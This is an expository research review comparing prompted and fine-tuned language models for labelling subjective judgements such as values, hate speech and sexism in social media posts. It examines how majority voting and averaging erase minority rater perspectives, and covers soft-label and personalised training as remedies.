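| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The last column leaves out Mistral 7B, which did worse. The other 12 models agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. In the Epstein study, zero-shot GPT-4o agreed with the raters less well than they agreed with one another.

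The comparison with human raters is weak evidence that newer models no longer need training, because the human standard was rather low. The raters were PhD students in political science who had no training on these particular tasks. They also did not discuss difficult cases, because the models could not have taken part. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. On one task, which asked whether political language was emotive, the raters' alpha was -0.02, about what random labelling would produce.

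The instructions may also have suited the models, because the researchers wrote them with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested. They checked the instructions against the original articles. The main findings held when they repeated the analysis on three studies that had published their own detailed instructions.

Better instructions can produce some of the improvement that training does. The clearer rules that raised the raters' alpha to 0.64 on one task also brought several models' alpha with the raters to between 0.54 and 0.64. But Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with these rules, perhaps because the rules were longer and more complex. Other changes to the prompt, such as giving the model a role to play, mattered little by comparison.

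Nakamura and colleagues also asked 165 American crowd workers to label 20 texts each. The crowd workers agreed with the three PhD students less than the models did. This is encouraging for anyone who wants labels like a political scientist's, but it is little evidence that the models can predict an ordinary crowd's answers. A prompted model could agree closely with PhD students and still predict the crowd's answers poorly.

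### The same model before and after training

Nakamura and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, so we can't tell from their results whether fine-tuning would have helped further. The clearest evidence comes from testing one model before and after fine-tuning.

Several such tests show gains for older models. *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* (Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues, 2024) used tweets and news articles labelled by trained political science students. Fine-tuning improved open-weight models enough to match or beat zero-shot GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did better still. Fine-tuning also helped Llama 3 8B on the offensive tweets that Lu and colleagues used. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) reports that, in a study by Kermani and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the same model's F1 for recognizing posts about anxiety from 0.74 to 0.86.

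In a much newer study, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released that year, on 500 labelled examples for each of 13 tests. They used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

The researchers also used the 500 examples without changing the language model. A second language model wrote many versions of a question, such as whether a tweet's author opposes a policy. The researchers asked the first model these questions about 400 of the examples and fit a logistic regression to convert its answers into labels. They kept the questions that worked best and had the second model revise them using examples that the system still got wrong. The final question could also include a few similar labelled examples.

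The table gives the results for the tasks that most resemble judging social media posts.

| Task | Qwen3.8-27B with improved questions | Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, three classes (HateXplain) | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.027 to 0.083 |
| Hate speech, three classes (Latent Hate) | 0.641 | 0.666 | -0.001 to 0.053 |
| Hate speech, six classes (Implicit Hate) | 0.604 | 0.635 | 0.002 to 0.061 |
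| Tweets for, against or neutral (EZ-STANCE) | 0.719 | 0.795 | 0.067 to 0.086 |

Fine-tuning still helped with newer models. It achieved a higher macro F1 score on all 13 tests, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of them after correcting for multiple tests.

But most of the improvement did not require fine-tuning. Averaged over the 13 tests, the improved questions and the regression raised Qwen's score by 22 points out of 100 compared with zero-shot prompting, and fine-tuning added about 6 more. These averages mix different measures, and three of the tests involve grading the same student essays, where zero-shot scores were very low. The comparison slightly disadvantages the improved questions, because the researchers developed them for another model.

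Šuppa and Kopčan also tried a simpler correction, which resembles the rescaling missing from the Epstein study. On most tasks, it only adjusts how readily a model chooses each label. For Qwen, it closed a median of 25% of the gap between the model's zero-shot score and the score of the best published method. If that result holds for GPT-4o and the 19 values, this kind of correction would produce some of the benefit of fine-tuning but not most of it.

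However, the share of the gap that rescaling closed varied a lot between tasks. For Jev, a TypeSafe model that Šuppa and Kopčan studied in more detail, rescaling closed 50% of the gap on HateXplain and none of it on Latent Hate. Both are three-class hate speech tasks, so the type of task is a poor guide to how much rescaling will help.

### Small trained models against large prompted ones

Other recent studies compare a small fine-tuned model with a larger prompted one. Their results can help someone choose between the two, but they don't show how much fine-tuning helps, because the models also differ in size, age and design.

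*Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) comes closest to the Epstein study. Four to seven raters scored how a social media post portrays a person or group, such as Hillary Clinton or religious people, on trust, sociability and competence. The researchers averaged these scores, which ranged from -3 to 3. They then trained BERTweet, a small language model for tweets, on 60% of the 1,633 pairings of a sentence with a person or group.

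The table gives the share of test items that each model scored exactly right, followed by the share it scored within one point of the right score.

| Judgement | Alpha among raters | Fine-tuned BERTweet | Zero-shot GPT-4o | Zero-shot GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.60 | 35%, 83% | 43%, 91% | 41%, 87% |
| Sociability | 0.50 | 46%, 88% | 44%, 92% | 31%, 83% |
| Competence | 0.30 | 36%, 86% | 34%, 80% | 28%, 73% |

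Neither approach was better overall. GPT-4o was better on trust, where raters agreed most, and BERTweet was slightly better on competence, where they agreed least. One possible reason is that knowing how these raters tend to use the scale helps a model more when the text does less to determine their ratings. Three judgements are too few to establish this pattern, but it would help explain why fine-tuning made such a difference to GPT-4o in the Epstein study, where agreement was also low.

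The newer GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-4o on all three judgements with zero-shot prompting. Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's exact accuracy on sociability from 31% to 40%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on every judgement. A model can become more capable in general without getting better at predicting a crowd's average score. The study did not fine-tune GPT-5.2 on the same ratings, so it doesn't show whether doing so would improve the model's predictions.

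The comparison by Huynh and Pham is less relevant to subjective judgement because nobody rated the posts. The label was the Reddit forum where a post appeared, so a post from the anxiety forum counted as about anxiety. Their results still show a risk of fine-tuning.

| Model | F1 for anxiety | F1 after deleting words such as "anxiety" |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| Fine-tuned MentalBERT | 0.831 | 0.702 |
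| Zero-shot GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.806 | 0.720 |
| Zero-shot Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.846 | Not tested |

The four models performed similarly on the original posts. When Huynh and Pham deleted the names of the conditions and related words, the fine-tuned Qwen model's performance fell far more than GPT-5.6 Luna's. About 69% of the anxiety posts contained such a word, so Qwen may have learned to rely on these words during fine-tuning. Qwen is also much older and smaller than Luna, and the study did not test it without fine-tuning, so the cause remains uncertain.

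Held-out posts from the same source wouldn't reveal this kind of shortcut, because it works on them too. If fine-tuned GPT-4o had learned, for example, that posts mentioning teachers usually score high on caring, its results on the Epstein test posts would look just as good. Deleting or replacing such words in the test posts would be an easy way to check.

### Rules that the label doesn't mention

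Šuppa and Kopčan also ran the broadest comparison. They took 24 papers published since 2024, most of which had trained a model for a particular task, and replaced the papers' models with Jev. Jev is a *typed decision model*, a new kind of model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Šuppa and Kopčan are not affiliated with TypeSafe or the other companies whose decision models they tested, and they paid list price for the models they accessed online.

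With zero-shot prompting, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on all 8 test sets where the published method had not learned from the paper's own labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had. Three other companies' decision models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions from October 2026, gave broadly similar results. Šuppa and Kopčan chose 15 of the 24 papers because they expected them to be hard, so prompting would probably do better on a random sample.

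They also looked for the reason in each of the 34 cases where Jev fell short. The most common reason, found in 18 cases, was a rule that the raters followed but that was missing from the label's name. In the Implicit Hate data, for example, raters used "incitement to violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, compared with 150 in the reference data. These explanations are partly a matter of judgement. A language model drafted them, and one of the authors checked them and changed the main cause in 7 of the 34 cases.

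The same problem may explain much of the result in another study. Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, collected 900 Reddit comments about three false or misleading claims, including that a billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California. Two raters labelled each comment as believing the claim, correcting it or doing neither. RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, reached a macro F1 of 0.62 after fine-tuning. The best zero-shot result was 0.50, from Claude Haiku 4.5, while the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.42.

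Sonnet did especially badly at finding comments that expressed belief in a claim. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its safety training, citing its refusal to label some comments. But it refused only 5 of the 900, and an older version of Sonnet labelled those.

The wording of the labels seems a better explanation. The researchers prompted models to judge whether a comment "spreads misinformation", but for the water claim the raters also counted general outrage at billionaires as belief. A comment can express anger at the rich without repeating anything false, so a model would have had no reason to choose that label. When the researchers replaced the general labels with specific ones, including "outrage", Sonnet's score on this claim rose by 0.28, to 0.65. This brought its average over the three claims to 0.57, much closer to RoBERTa's 0.62. The researchers wrote the specific labels after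 studying the labelled comments, so these results, like RoBERTa's, depended on the raters' work.

If missing rules are the problem, adding them to the prompt should help. Šuppa and Kopčan took 65 sentences about raters' conventions from their improved questions and added them to the original ones. This raised Jev's score by 2.5 points on average, after correcting how readily it chose each label. The complete improved questions raised it by 14.4 points. Perhaps the sentences described the conventions poorly, or perhaps labelled examples convey things about a group's judgement that are hard to put into a rule. The second explanation seems especially likely for qualities like humility, because raters may not know why one post strikes them as humble and another does not.

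Šuppa and Kopčan could not tell from a task's description whether prompting would be enough. Running Jev cost about 5 cents per 1,000 items, so a researcher can try it. The human labels needed to check the answers cost more, and they have to come from the people whose judgement the researcher wants to predict.

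## What does a consensus model miss about minority readings?

Even when the right people label the posts, a consensus leaves out some of their readings. Researchers can lose a minority reading when they take a vote, average the scores, or choose which posts to train on.

Majority voting discards minority readings. Suppose one person in five finds a certain kind of remark hateful, and five people rate each remark. Those who find it hateful will be in the majority on only about 6% of the remarks. The other 94% will be labeled "not hateful", with no record of any rater who disagreed.

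Averaging lets a minority reading affect the label, but it can produce a label that no rater chose, as with the disability post. If three raters give a post 0 for humility and three give it 6, the label is 3, which none of the six believes.

Filtering for agreement removes the remarks on which the minority reading appears. If researchers keep only the remarks on which all five raters agree, about one in a thousand of those left will be labeled "hateful". The rest look less contested than they are, because on a third of all remarks the five raters happen to include nobody who holds the minority view.

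The filter that Epstein and colleagues used is less strict, because it ranks posts by how well raters agree across all 19 values. Take their post about the football player who thanked his teacher, which one rater read as a story about caring and dependability and another as a story about success. Suppose that seven people rated it and split into two camps, with 0 for every value not shown here:

| Value | Four raters | Three raters | Rounded mean |
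|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Dependability | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Achievement | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Public image | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Nine of the 21 pairs of raters agree perfectly, and the other 12 each have a correlation of -0.12. The average correlation across all pairs is 0.36, well above the real average of 0.20, so the post would probably be among the 600 of 1,000 posts that the researchers kept. Its label would then describe it as weakly expressing four values, though no rater read it that way.

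The filter is more likely to remove posts with more than two readings. If the seven raters split 3–2–2 among three readings of this kind, the agreement score falls to 0.15. Some posts that divide raters into two camps still pass the filter.

In use, the model must still score both the posts people agree on and the posts they don't. It returns 19 numbers for each post, with no sign of whether people agreed. Users would also struggle to guess which posts are contested, since Epstein and colleagues found no general pattern in the wording or context of the posts people disagreed about.

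### Two readings of a solar storm

Another post in the Epstein study warned that the most intense solar storm in decades might soon hit Earth. One rater called it a "great post to give others information about world shifting weather events". Epstein and colleagues take this as a judgement that sharing the warning showed care or concern for all people. Another rater wrote that the northern lights were beautiful and "a good reminder of the beauty of earth". The researchers connect this reading with humility and the preservation of nature.

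One rater judged the act of posting, and the other judged the subject of the post. The instructions asked whether the post reflected each value, which allows either reading.

Seeing humility in the storm fits the study's definition, even though it may look like a mistake. A group of sunspots 16 times the size of Earth could well make people feel insignificant. However, the rater's comment mentions only beauty, and the idea that the storm shows how small people are is the researchers' interpretation.

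The rating form may have widened the disagreement about the football player. Achievement and caring were in different branches, so a rater who opened only one branch never saw the value in the other. That separation can't explain the disagreement about the storm, because caring, concern for all people, humility and nature were in the same branch.

These two posts show that attentive people can read the same post differently, but not how often this happens. Epstein and colleagues chose them as illustrations from more than 5,000 posts, and giving a reason was optional.

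### Do a rater's own values matter?

The ratings give some evidence that the differences are systematic. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly raters held the value predicted whether they saw it in posts. The eight were dominance, control of resources, achievement, independent thought, independent action, stimulation, personal security and societal security. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read, which would mean those who hold a value see it more often. But their text doesn't give the direction of the link for each value.

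Chance alone would produce about one such result in 19 tests, and there were eight. But many of the links between holding one value and seeing a different one were also significant, possibly because some people give higher scores to everything. Individual raters were furthest from the consensus on caring and humility, which are not among the eight, so raters' own values don't seem to explain the largest disagreements.

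Republican raters were also more likely to see hedonism, independent thought, independent action, stimulation, humility and the preservation of nature in posts. About 29% of the raters leaned Republican and about 30% leaned Democrat, so neither party would usually dominate the consensus. But the mix on any one post depends on chance. With six randomly chosen raters per post, about 13% of posts would have no Republican rater (0.71⁶).

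The personalised model, which adjusts the consensus model's scores using a rater's answers to 25 questions, improved predictions more for men and for Republicans than for other raters. The consensus model may have fitted these groups worse, but the larger gain doesn't prove it. For example, if the consensus model's scores had a correlation of 0.31 with men's ratings and 0.28 with women's, and personalisation raised these to 0.36 and 0.31, men would gain more even though the consensus model fitted them better to begin with. The gain also depends on how informative the 25 answers are, which may differ between groups. Comparing the groups' correlations before personalisation would show which groups the consensus model fitted worse.

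### Who gets outvoted?

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how well majority votes represent the people who cast them in three datasets, covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. They compared each rater's labels with the majority's using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance.

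The majority label represented most raters about equally well on whether a text expressed joy. But agreement with the majority, measured by kappa, was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 raters on disgust, and for more than 450 of 1,481 on whether a text was positive. Some of these low scores must be due to chance, because the sentiment raters labelled only about 40 texts each. But each rater's own vote also counted towards the majority, which inflated the measured agreement.

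Differences between social groups were much smaller than differences between individuals. In the sentiment data, average agreement with the majority was 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters, with a standard deviation of about 0.26 in each group. If both distributions are roughly normal, a randomly chosen White rater would agree with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black rater about 55% of the time. Differences by gender and politics were not significant. The evidence for the racial difference may be weaker than its p-value of 0.03 suggests. The test appears to use 2,390 data points, although the dataset has only 1,481 raters, so it may have counted some people more than once.

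Beliefs can divide raters far more than race does. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts, five of which were prejudiced against Black people. They also asked the raters about their attitudes, including denial of racial inequality and resentment of racial minorities. Raters who scored higher on this scale of racist beliefs tended to find the five posts less racist (a correlation of -0.57) and less offensive (-0.51).

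Black raters gave the posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and White raters gave them 3.59. In this sample, that difference corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1 between race and rating. Comparing race with beliefs somewhat favours beliefs, because the belief scale asked about the same subject as the posts. Even so, a researcher who recruits a racially balanced crowd but ignores raters' beliefs could miss most of the disagreement.

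In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black people rating each post. Those who scored higher on racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Sap and colleagues also tested PerspectiveAPI, a widely used toxicity detector, and found that its scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs than to those of people who scored low.

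### Do models serve the targets of abuse worse?

People attacked in a post may notice things that other raters miss. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) used a dataset in which five people rated each text's offensiveness from 0 to 4. Their baseline, a RoBERTa model trained to predict ratings from the text alone, had a mean absolute error of 0.49 when predicting the average rating from all of a text's raters, but 0.76 when predicting the average from raters who belonged to the group the text targeted.

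Most of this gap could come from averaging. Few of a text's five raters belong to the targeted group, often perhaps only one, and an average of one or two ratings is harder to predict than an average of five. The errors for individual ratings were almost the same, at 0.88 for all raters and 0.89 for members of the targeted group. These figures don't show that RoBERTa modeled the judgments of the targets of abuse any worse than other people's.

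The comparison could also hide a real difference, because Fleisig and colleagues used GPT-2 to identify the targeted group, and it got the complete list of groups right for only 58 of the 100 texts they checked. A better test would compare members of the targeted group with an equal number of other people who rated the same texts. Adding the raters' demographics and survey answers to the model's input reduced the error in predicting the targeted group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59, so these raters' ratings were at least partly predictable.

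*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fits a model made of readable rules to each demographic group's safety labels and compares it with one fitted to the majority vote. Most groups had rules that picked out items they considered unsafe and the majority considered safe. Such rules are better evidence that a group judges differently than a count of disagreements is, because random slips wouldn't follow a rule. But a model with enough rules can also fit slips, so the rules need testing on items that weren't used to produce them.

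The rules explained less of the disagreement for women, White people, graduates and Generation Z. The paper's explanation is that these groups were the majority in their categories, so their rules were already close to the majority's.

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) prompted four small Qwen and Llama models to score posts from four datasets, and looked for labels that a model chose but no human rater had. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were more confident in these labels than the two smaller ones, so a model's confidence is a poor sign that anyone shares its reading.

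The researchers then looked at which people the models resembled. For each human label, they calculated a mismatch score, which is high when the model gave that label a low probability. They summarized each rater by the quartiles of these scores and each model by the quartiles of its scores on posts where it had matched nobody. For each model, they ranked the raters by how similar their quartiles were to the model's. If demographic groups didn't differ, about 25% of each group would fall in the most similar quarter.

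The figure was 21–22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa when the model's summary came from the other three datasets, and 28–29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. Lai and colleagues suggest that the models' original training data under-represents African views.

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence:

- The African group had 169 people and the Oceanian group had 133. In groups of this size, the share typically varies by three or four percentage points through chance alone.
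- When the model's summary came from the same dataset as the raters, the African group's share ranged from 13% to 27%, depending on the model.
- Lai and colleagues stress that the four models gave nearly identical results on the other datasets. But the published shares correspond to whole numbers of people only if the analysis counted each rater four times, perhaps once per model. Pooling the models would make their results look alike.
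- The model's summary comes only from posts on which it disagreed with everyone. A rater who resembles it might be someone the model predicts badly.

The models were also prompted, not fine-tuned on consensus labels, so the study shows little about what such training does to minority readings.

Some researchers now take votes among language models too. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) used votes among three models to label nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US election for conspiracy theories, hate speech, satire and two other categories. The models agreed with one another more than human raters did (average alpha 0.70 versus 0.62). This consistency is useful if the models are right, but models that learned from similar text may all miss the same alternative reading, and a vote among them would then hide the disagreement completely. The study had only 34 human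 raters, too few to show reliably how readings differ between political groups.

### When the subtle label loses

A majority vote can also make certain kinds of content rarer in the data. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) studied posts from Gab and Reddit in which three trained raters sorted sexist remarks into 11 categories. They compared the majority's label with the label the fewest raters chose.

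Five categories that are harder to recognize, including backhanded compliments and condescending advice, made up 26% of the least popular labels but only 11% of the majority labels. Fine-tuning made this underrepresentation worse. In the test data, 3.3% of the majority labels were "condescending", but BERT and RoBERTa, each trained on majority labels, chose that category only 0.15% of the time. This is partly because small classifiers often neglect categories with few examples, and majority voting made those examples rarer.

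Raters could choose only one category per post. If a post contained both a slur and a dehumanizing comparison, most chose the slur, which is easier to spot. Two raters could therefore agree completely about a post and still label it differently. Letting raters choose several categories would keep both observations without changing the voting.

### Mistake or perspective?

Pandya and colleagues tested the main objection to preserving minority labels, which is that many of them are wrong. They sampled 100 contested posts from each of two datasets and had an expert decide whether each minority label was defensible. In a dataset of tweets with five crowd workers per post, the expert accepted 69% of the disagreements as valid. The accepted disagreements were commonly about compliments that compared women to delicate flowers and casual uses of gendered insults.

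One remark in the Gab and Reddit data read "Thank God my wife is not like that, this lady is crazy". Two raters saw no sexism in it, while the third labeled it a backhanded compliment. The expert accepted that label because the remark praises one woman by insulting another. The expert rejected the same label for a post saying that only men should be soldiers and police officers, because the post contains no compliment.

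The 69% figure probably overstates how many of the outvoted raters had a considered view. The expert was asked whether someone could justify the label, not why the rater had chosen it. With only two options, "sexist" and "not sexist", a careless rater will often pick an answer that someone else can defend. GPT-3.5 agreed with the expert in 87% of cases, but it was also assessing whether a label could be justified. Even by this generous standard, nearly a third of the disagreements were noise, so a model trained to reproduce every minority label would learn many mistakes.

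The outvoted rater is sometimes the less sensitive one. All five workers agreed on 66% of the tweets. Majority voting labelled about 31% of tweets sexist, and taking the minority's answer wherever there was one raised this only to 34%. Those figures imply that the minority answer was "not sexist" in nearly half of the contested cases.

Researchers can find out more by collecting further evidence from the raters themselves. The table shows what each test would typically reveal.

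| Test | Slip | Unclear instructions | Different reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person rates the post again | The answer usually changes | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same |
| The rater gives a reason | The reason is missing or doesn't fit the post | The reason uses another definition | The reason fits the post and the definition |
| Researchers compare the rater's other answers | No pattern | The same misunderstanding recurs | The same reading recurs |
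| Raters get a clearer codebook | Little change | Answers converge | The split remains |

Asking people to rate the same comment twice takes little extra work and gives a better idea of who really holds a minority view. Suppose that 10% of people really find a comment toxic, and that everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 12% of the time, the average rate that Gordon and colleagues found for toxic comments. Then only 45% of people who call the comment toxic once really hold that view, compared with 86% of those who call it toxic twice. The second rating needs to come late enough that people don't just remember their first answer.

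Asking raters for their reasons can distinguish a different reading from a stable misunderstanding, which repeated ratings can't do. If raters E and F explained their scores for the disability post using the everyday meaning of humility, the researchers could show them the study's definition again and ask whether they wanted to change those scores. This is fairer than assuming that the four raters who gave 0 were the ones who followed the definition. However, people can invent a reason afterwards for an answer they gave carelessly.

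Comparing raters' other answers works best when raters have many items in common. In the Epstein study, two raters had on average only 0.17 posts in common. Researchers could still group people by the values they tend to see, but they couldn't directly check whether two people interpret the same posts the same way. Giving everyone the same five or ten posts in addition to their random ones would solve this with little extra work.

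Nakamura and colleagues found that a clearer codebook can remove a great deal of disagreement. But convergence alone doesn't prove that raters had misunderstood, because they may follow a new rule that they think is wrong. Asking raters both what the rule requires and what they think themselves would distinguish misunderstanding from disagreement with the rule. Definitions also don't always produce agreement. Sap and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters disagreed widely about hate speech even when they had a definition.

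### When one rule must apply to everyone

Sometimes people need a single answer. A platform can let users hide posts that offend them, but deleting a post removes it for everyone. Users need to know the rule in advance, and two people who post the same thing should get the same result, whichever raters or moderators see it. A researcher who wants to know whether hate speech has increased over ten years also needs a fixed definition, or a change in the raters could look like a change in the posts.

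These are good reasons to have one standard, but they don't mean the standard should be a majority vote. Pandya and colleagues suggest that the standard should depend on its purpose. A live-streaming channel that tolerates no sexism might want to catch every remark that someone could reasonably find sexist, while a large platform might remove only what most users would call sexist.

One way to make a single rule more sensitive is to require objections from two of five raters instead of three. If 30% of people object to a post, at least three of the five raters will object 16% of the time, but at least two will object 47% of the time. The lower threshold also makes harmless posts more likely to be removed. If only 10% of people object, the chance of removal rises from about 1% to 8%. Researchers can compare such rules only if they keep the individual answers.

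A more sensitive rule also gives more weight to objections that a platform may not want to act on. In Sap and colleagues' studies, conservative raters were more likely to find posts in African American English offensive. If two objections were enough to remove a post, two such raters could get a harmless post removed because of its dialect. A platform can write a rule that excludes dialect as a reason for removal.

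## Can a model be trained to keep the disagreement?

A researcher who wants to keep minority judgments can train a model to predict the spread of answers to a post, such as 60% "hateful" and 40% "not hateful", or to predict how each person would answer. Both approaches need the individual ratings, which voting and averaging discard.

### Training on the spread of answers

A model that predicts the spread trains on soft labels. The loss is the cross-entropy loss described earlier, weighted by the share of raters who chose each answer:

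loss = −sum of (share of raters × log(model's probability)).

Suppose 60% of raters call a remark hateful, 30% call it offensive and 10% call it normal. The table uses natural logarithms to compare two models' predictions.

| Model's probabilities | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the hard label "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 0.9, 0.08, 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.11 |

The more confident model has the lower loss on the hard label, but the model that matches the raters has the lower loss on the soft label. No model can get below 0.90 with this soft label, because even someone who knows the shares can't tell which answer the next rater will give. A model's excess over that minimum is its *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the raters, which is 0 for the first model and 0.31 for the second.

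Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained classifiers on soft labels and on majority votes from the same raters. The classifiers judged how two sentences are related, how polite an email is, and what a small image shows.

| Data | Raters per item | KL, majority votes | KL, soft labels | Accuracy, majority votes | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
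| Sentence pairs | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Emails | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Images | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the raters' answers on all three datasets. Accuracy improved on the sentence pairs, and the differences on the other two were small enough to be due to chance. The divergence between the predictions and the raters' answers fell by 32% for the images, 13% for the sentence pairs and 16% for the emails, an average of about 20%. Singh and colleagues report the average as 32%, which is the figure for the images alone.

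A model can also reduce its divergence by making all its predictions less confident. For yes-or-no questions, Cheng and colleagues' theory suggests that training on majority votes and then dividing all the model's log-odds by the same number could do this. Singh and colleagues did not test such a correction, but they did check whether the classifiers were uncertain about the same items as people. Training on soft labels raised the correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty from 0.13 to 0.28 for the sentence pairs and from 0.35 to 0.49 for the images. Dividing all the log-odds by one number would hardly change which items have the least confident predictions, so the classifiers probably learned something from the soft labels about which items divide people.

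The researchers trained only a small classifier and did not fine-tune a language model. An existing model turned each text or image into a fixed list of numbers, called an *embedding*, which the classifier took as input. Fine-tuning GPT-4o changes the model that processes the post, so the benefit could be larger or smaller than in this study.

### How many ratings does each post need?

Six raters per item may be enough for training. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) collected about six labels for each of several thousand images of digits, some of them artificial blends of two digits. Earlier work had used about 50 labels per image.

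They also separated two effects that earlier studies had mixed up. Collecting new labels can change the most popular answer, so soft labels may help simply because they correct old mistakes. Replacing the original computer-generated labels with the new majority votes lowered a small network's KL divergence from 1.61 to 0.91 on blended digits that people disagreed about. Soft labels from the same people lowered it further, to 0.48. Soft labels made almost no difference on digits that everyone agreed about. Reading a blended digit is a much simpler judgement than finding humility in a post, and Pavlovic and colleagues caution against assuming that the results carry over to language.

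Six ratings still give a poor estimate for any single post. If 30% of people would call a post hateful, the share among six raters is typically off by about 19 percentage points. These errors largely cancel out over thousands of training posts, but in testing they add to the measured distance between the model and the raters, so test posts need more ratings than training posts.

The training posts may not need a soft label. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes a method that draws one rater's answer at random for each post on each pass through the data. In the example above, it would draw "hateful" 60% of the time, so the expected loss is the same as with the soft label. Individual training steps are noisier, especially for posts that raters disagree on.

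This is useful with a service such as OpenAI's, where customers upload prompts and written answers. Epstein and colleagues could have uploaded each rater's scores as a separate example. With seven raters per post, their 600 posts would have produced 4,200 examples. At the 2024 price and 1,500 tokens per example, one pass would have cost about $158, compared with about $22 for the consensus labels.

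Training on each rater's complete answer would also preserve which scores go together. For the invented ratings of the post about the football player, 19 separate soft labels would show that four raters scored caring highly and three scored achievement highly, but not that these were different people. A language model writes its scores one after another, so it could learn that a high score for caring makes a high score for achievement less likely on such a post. Sampling many answers to the same post could then show the two groups of raters.

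*SHALA-LLM* (2026) proposes a different method, in which a language model writes the probability of each answer as text. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when its probabilities are close to the share of raters who chose each answer, and the size of the reward depends on how much the raters disagreed.

### Twenty-five questions about a person

A spread shows how many people disagree about a post but not who they are. Epstein and colleagues' personalised model predicts one person's scores for a post from the consensus model's scores for it and that person's answers to 25 questions.

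The researchers chose the questions using a pilot study in which 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values, which gave 570 combinations of a post and a value. From each score, they subtracted the average for that combination, leaving only the disagreement. They used *principal component analysis* to find the main patterns in how people differ. One pattern might be that people who see more caring than average in one post also see more tradition in another. For each of the 25 strongest patterns, they took the combination that contributed most to it and turned it into a question.

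One question shows a post about getting the nice plates out for the holidays and asks how strongly it reflects novelty. Another asks about pleasure in the same post, and none asks about humility.

The 25 patterns account for 86% of the disagreement in the pilot, but the strongest 25 patterns would account for roughly 60% even if every score were random, because 51 people can differ from their average in at most 50 independent ways. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that other raters and posts might have led to different questions.

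For each value, they then trained a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, here 500. Each tree makes its prediction by checking a series of simple conditions, such as whether the consensus model gave the post more than 2 for caring, and then whether the person gave at least 4 on a certain question. The forests were trained on individual ratings of 3,000 posts. The consensus model's score for a value was typically the most useful input for predicting a person's score on that value. The personalised model therefore includes the consensus model, and if the consensus model misses something in a post, the forests have little other information about that post.

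Personalisation raised the average correlation with individual raters from 0.294 to 0.334. This gain was about a third of the gain from fine-tuning. The forests changed the scores for humility most, by an average of 0.77 points, followed by caring and dependability, by about 0.66 each. They changed the scores for personal security least, by 0.34 points.

It may seem odd that humility changed most when none of the questions asks about it. The other answers may show whether someone tends to find values in almost any post, which would help to predict their humility scores too. But some of the change may have nothing to do with the person:

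- The consensus model learned to give whole numbers, while a forest's average can be a decimal. If the decimals were evenly spread, the distance to the nearest whole number would average 0.25 points.
- Decimals also break ties. When the consensus model gives both humility and dominance a 0, a forest might predict 0.6 and 0.1. That ranking would match most raters better, simply because people see humility more often.
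- The forests had ratings of 3,000 posts to learn from, and the consensus model had only 600.

A forest that received the consensus scores without the 25 answers would show how much of the gain comes from knowing the person. Epstein and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Age, gender and race add little

Demographic details are a poor substitute for a questionnaire. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on American raters' judgments of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive texts were. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the rater's ID number, or both.

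On new texts rated by people from the training data, demographic details improved the predictions somewhat, and the ID number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the ID number alone. An ID number is meaningless in itself, but the model could link it to that person's labels in the training data.

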